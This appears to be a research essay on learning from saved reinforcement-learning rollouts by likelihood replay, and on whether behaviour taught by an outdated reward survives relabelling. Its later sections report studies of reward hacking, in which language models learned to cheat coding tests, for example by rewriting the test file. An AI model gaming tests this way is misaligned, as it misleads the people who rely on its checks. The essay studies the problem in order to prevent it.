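Deleting every stored score would remove the outdated labels but leave the responses. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn from the responses alone. They saved every rollout from a reinforcement learning run, went back to the starting model and trained it to reproduce the saved text. This training used no rewards and did not separate right answers from wrong ones, yet the resulting model was about as good as the one trained with reinforcement learning.

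### Replaying a run without its rewards

The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1,000 steps on Polaris-53K, a set of math problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, a verifier marked them right or wrong, and MaxRL updated the policy. MaxRL is an algorithm that resembles GRPO but divides each advantage by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation, which gives hard problems more weight. By the end, the archive held about 4.1 million answers. Sheng and colleagues made similar archives with a 4-billion-parameter model and with Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

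The student took one update on each saved batch, in the original order. Each update raised the probability of every token in the batch, which the researchers call *maximum likelihood replay*. They compared the student with the original run on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over values of $k$ from 1 to 32. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The columns for the untrained model give its gap from the same run.

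| Benchmark | Student, average over the run | Untrained model, average over the run | Student, at the end | Untrained model, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| AIME25 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.6 | 49.0 | 0.3 | 71.9 |

Replay also recovered the final performance of runs that used GRPO and RLOO, another policy-gradient method.

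The puzzle result is the most convincing. Some of the improvement in mathematics seems to be fairly general, because training on puzzles alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 57.4% to 67.4%, compared with 70.8% after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics, however, raised the share of puzzles solved only from 2.1% to 3.4%, while training on puzzles raised it to 69.7%. A student that matches the puzzle-trained model on puzzles must have learned to solve them from the saved answers.

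### Order and the last few batches

Sheng and colleagues then trained three students on the same mathematics archive in different orders. The student trained in reverse order rose from about 57% to 70% accuracy on MATH-500 over the first 100 updates, while it was imitating the latest batches, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest ones. The accuracy of a student trained on the batches in random order levelled off below that of the original run. All three students trained on every response once, so the difference came from which policies they had imitated most recently.

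Likelihood fitting should produce this result, because a student that perfectly fits a batch generated by policy $\pi_t$ becomes $\pi_t$. A student trained on the batches in order therefore finishes one step behind the original run, and a student trained on them in reverse finishes as the untrained model.

It also means the early batches may be unnecessary. Sheng and colleagues started again from the untrained model and trained it repeatedly on only the 4,096 responses from the last step. The final gap was 0.7 points on MATH-500 and 0.8 on AIME25, and the same method on the last puzzle batch left a gap of 0.9. These students were trained on 0.1% of the responses in their archives.

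Replaying only the last batch wasn't always enough. For SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a much smaller model trained on grade-school mathematics, the gap was 5.2 points after replaying the last batch, 3.0 after the last five and 0.9 after the last 50. In a maze task, replaying the last batch gave a success rate of 15.7% and replaying the last ten gave 24.7%, compared with 25.2% for the original run.

Using several batches changes what the student is aiming for. With equal weight on the last $m$ batches of a $T$-step run, the best possible fit is

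$$q^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m}^{T-1}\pi_t(y\mid x),$$

which is the average of the last $m$ policies. This is close to the final policy only if the policy was changing slowly by then.

Reuse was less successful in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026), perhaps because the rollouts came from a wider mixture of policies. Other models were trained on correct responses chosen at random from a whole run. On average, they scored 1.95 points lower in mathematics and 4.44 points lower in coding than models trained on fresh answers from the final model. The older policies probably explain part of the gap, but there was also more fresh data. In coding, it came from 20,480 tasks, while the saved rollouts covered at most 3,840.

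### Why replaying the original updates collapsed

Sheng and colleagues had first tried the more obvious approach of repeating the original MaxRL updates on the saved responses, with the same rewards in the same order. This would have reproduced the run exactly if every calculation had been identical, but accuracy on MATH-500 improved briefly and then fell almost to zero by step 100. With importance ratios capped at 2, the student's accuracy stayed close to the original run's until about step 600, then dropped sharply.

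Their explanation starts from the update for a single prompt. Let $\pi$ be the policy that wrote the responses, $\hat\pi$ the student, $p$ the share of $\pi$'s responses that are correct, and $w$ the weight that the algorithm gives the prompt. The expected update is

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-p)\,\nabla\log\hat\pi(y)\big].$$

Now let $\pi^+$ be the distribution of $\pi$'s correct responses. The same update is the gradient of

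$$w\,p\,\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

The KL divergence measures how poorly $\hat\pi$ predicts samples from another distribution, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training increases the expression in brackets, so the first term moves the student towards the correct responses. The second term, which comes from subtracting the baseline $p$, moves the student away from the policy that generated the archive.

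In the original run, this second term has no effect because $\hat\pi$ and $\pi$ are the same policy, which makes its gradient zero. During replay, small numerical differences soon separate the two policies, and the term then widens the gap. The term also has no upper limit, so the student can keep raising the objective by making archived wrong answers less and less likely.

For example, suppose $\pi$ gives a correct answer half the time and each of two wrong answers a quarter of the time. A wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.5. The student still gives the correct answer half the time, but now gives the first wrong answer only 1% of the time. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, the expected changes to the first wrong answer's score are as follows.

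| Training | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the student's own answers | $0.01 \times (-0.5) = -0.005$ |
| Policy gradient on the archive | $0.25 \times (-0.5) = -0.125$ |
| Likelihood fitting on the archive | $0.25 - 0.01 = +0.24$ |

When a wrong answer is already rare, policy-gradient replay pushes its probability down 25 times as hard as ordinary training would. Likelihood fitting brings the probability back up, because it minimises the same $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ that the baseline term increases. This would make the student slightly worse at the problem, but it keeps the student close to a policy that works. In a real language model, wrong answers share most of their wording with right ones, so pushing the wrong ones down without limit can damage both.

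Marek and Ryabinin (2026) similarly found, in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, that training on a fixed archive was stable only if correct answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0, with no negative values. They propose *score centering*, which subtracts the average update direction that the archive's policy would produce regardless of reward. When Sheng and colleagues tried it on SmolLM2, it reduced the drift, but the student still eventually fell behind, even when they added importance ratios.

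*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that capping the ratios brings back part of the problem, because adding a constant to every reward then changes the update. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) say in *Regularized Score Centering* that even score centering can fail when the trained policy is far from the one that generated the data. They add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the other, which made training more stable. After a reward change, though, such a penalty would also keep the policy near its old behaviour until newer rollouts arrived.

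Replayed policy gradients don't always collapse. In an image-classification test with 1,024 guesses per image, they scored within 0.6 points of the original run at every $k$. Likelihood replay scored about 4 points worse than the original with a single guess.

### What this implies when the reward changes

Each of these runs used one fixed reward, so applying the results to a changed reward is an inference. The reward affected which responses the original model learned to write, and those responses were enough to teach the student. Responses that a model learned to write under an old reward should therefore be able to teach the behaviour that reward favoured, even if every label has been deleted. Recomputing the labels wouldn't help if the student imitates all the responses, because likelihood training doesn't use the labels.

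How much old behaviour the student learns would depend on which batches it imitates. Suppose the reward changes at step 980 of a 1,000-step run and the student trains on the last 50 batches. About 30 of the 50 policies in its target mixture would never have trained on the new reward. If it trained on only the last batch, it would copy a policy that had trained on the new reward for about 20 steps, including any old habits that policy still had. The reverse-order experiment suggests that a model that has already adapted could also lose the new behaviour by imitating older rollouts.

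The goblin metaphors are a real example of this. Fine-tuning examples have no reward attached, so OpenAI had no label to correct. It removed the reward and also filtered out training data that contained the creature words. Those words are easy to search for, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Many other habits are harder to search for.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a more harmful habit. They asked a stronger model to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test file. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When it was first trained to imitate the solutions, it still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to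 cheat after the same preparation.

Correct labels would have helped in this case, because a checker that examined the arithmetic itself would have rejected the roughly 190 cheating solutions. But the later training used the same faulty tests, so the experiment doesn't show how long the tendency would survive under a corrected reward.

Training a model only on correctly labeled honest solutions can still make it cheat more. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass coding tests by any means, including special-casing incorrect tests. They kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without that prompt. It then cheated more often than a model trained on the same kind of honest solutions whose prompt was not changed before training. Half of the honest solutions included reasoning that mentioned the test cases,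 and about a third stated an intention to pass them. This reasoning came from the prompt rather than an old reward, but a superseded reward could plausibly leave similar reasoning in responses that a new grader accepts.

### Imitating old responses and rescoring them

New labels can affect training only if the method uses them. In the three-action example, suppose an old policy left an archive with 90% A, 1% B and 9% C. A student that imitates the whole archive, ignoring the labels, will choose A 90% of the time, even though A now earns no reward.

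The developer could instead weight each response by its new reward, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that when no reward is negative, the basic policy gradient on old data moves the policy towards this reward-weighted version of the archive. Multiplying each response's share of the archive by its reward gives 0, 0.01 and 0.054, so the student would produce B 16% of the time and C, the compromise, 84%. B stays uncommon even though every label is new, because the old policy produced so few examples of it. Replaying verified successes has the same limitation, since it can copy only what earlier policies produced.

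Subtracting a baseline lets the new rewards actively discourage A. The average new reward in the archive is 0.064, so the advantages are −0.064 for A, +0.936 for B and +0.536 for C. With exact importance ratios, training would follow the new reward and eventually reach B. Without them, the score for C would rise about five times as fast as B's. A developer who wants the new labels to discourage old behaviour therefore needs negative advantages, but these also make training on old responses unstable.

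A study of older methods suggests that new labels can have surprisingly little effect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on fixed datasets after negating the true rewards or replacing them with zeros or random numbers. On expert data for two of the robots, every algorithm still learned expert-level movement. Negating the rewards amounts to relabelling the whole dataset with a new reward, and in these cases it did not change the behaviour.

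This happened because the algorithms avoid actions whose results aren't in the data, and expert data show essentially one way to behave. On datasets from many different policies, wrong labels generally worsened performance. An archive that spans a reward change may well be varied enough for new labels to work, but one recorded long after a policy settled into its old behaviour may not be.

### The missing experiment

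None of these studies changes the reward partway through a run and then replays the archive. The puzzles from Khalifa and colleagues would suit such a test, because the experimenter can compute both the faulty reward and the correct one cheaply. One of their models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. A team could train it on the faulty tests for 500 steps, switch to the correct check for another 500, and save everything. Three students would then start from the original model:

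- The first imitates responses that passed at the time, so it keeps the old labels.
- The second imitates responses that pass the correct check, so all its labels are new.
- The third imitates every response and has no labels.

Using likelihood training for all three students would keep the labels as the main difference between them. Each student should be trained on the archive both in order and shuffled, since students that finish on the same late batches might end up similar regardless of their labels. A fourth model, trained with the correct reward from the start, would show what the policy looks like without the old reward.

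As a rough example for the shuffled archive, suppose that in the first half 60% of responses cheat successfully, 20% are honest and correct, and 20% fail. In the second half, half are honest and correct and half fail. A student that fits its data perfectly would cheat 46% of the time with the old labels, 30% with no labels, and never with the new ones. Deleting the labels would be better than keeping the old ones, because filtering by the old labels removes honest failures but leaves the cheating in.

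The student with new labels would be the most informative. It would have seen no successful cheating, but half the archive would still come from a model that had learned to cheat. The team could train it further on the faulty tests, alongside the fourth model, and compare how quickly each began to cheat.
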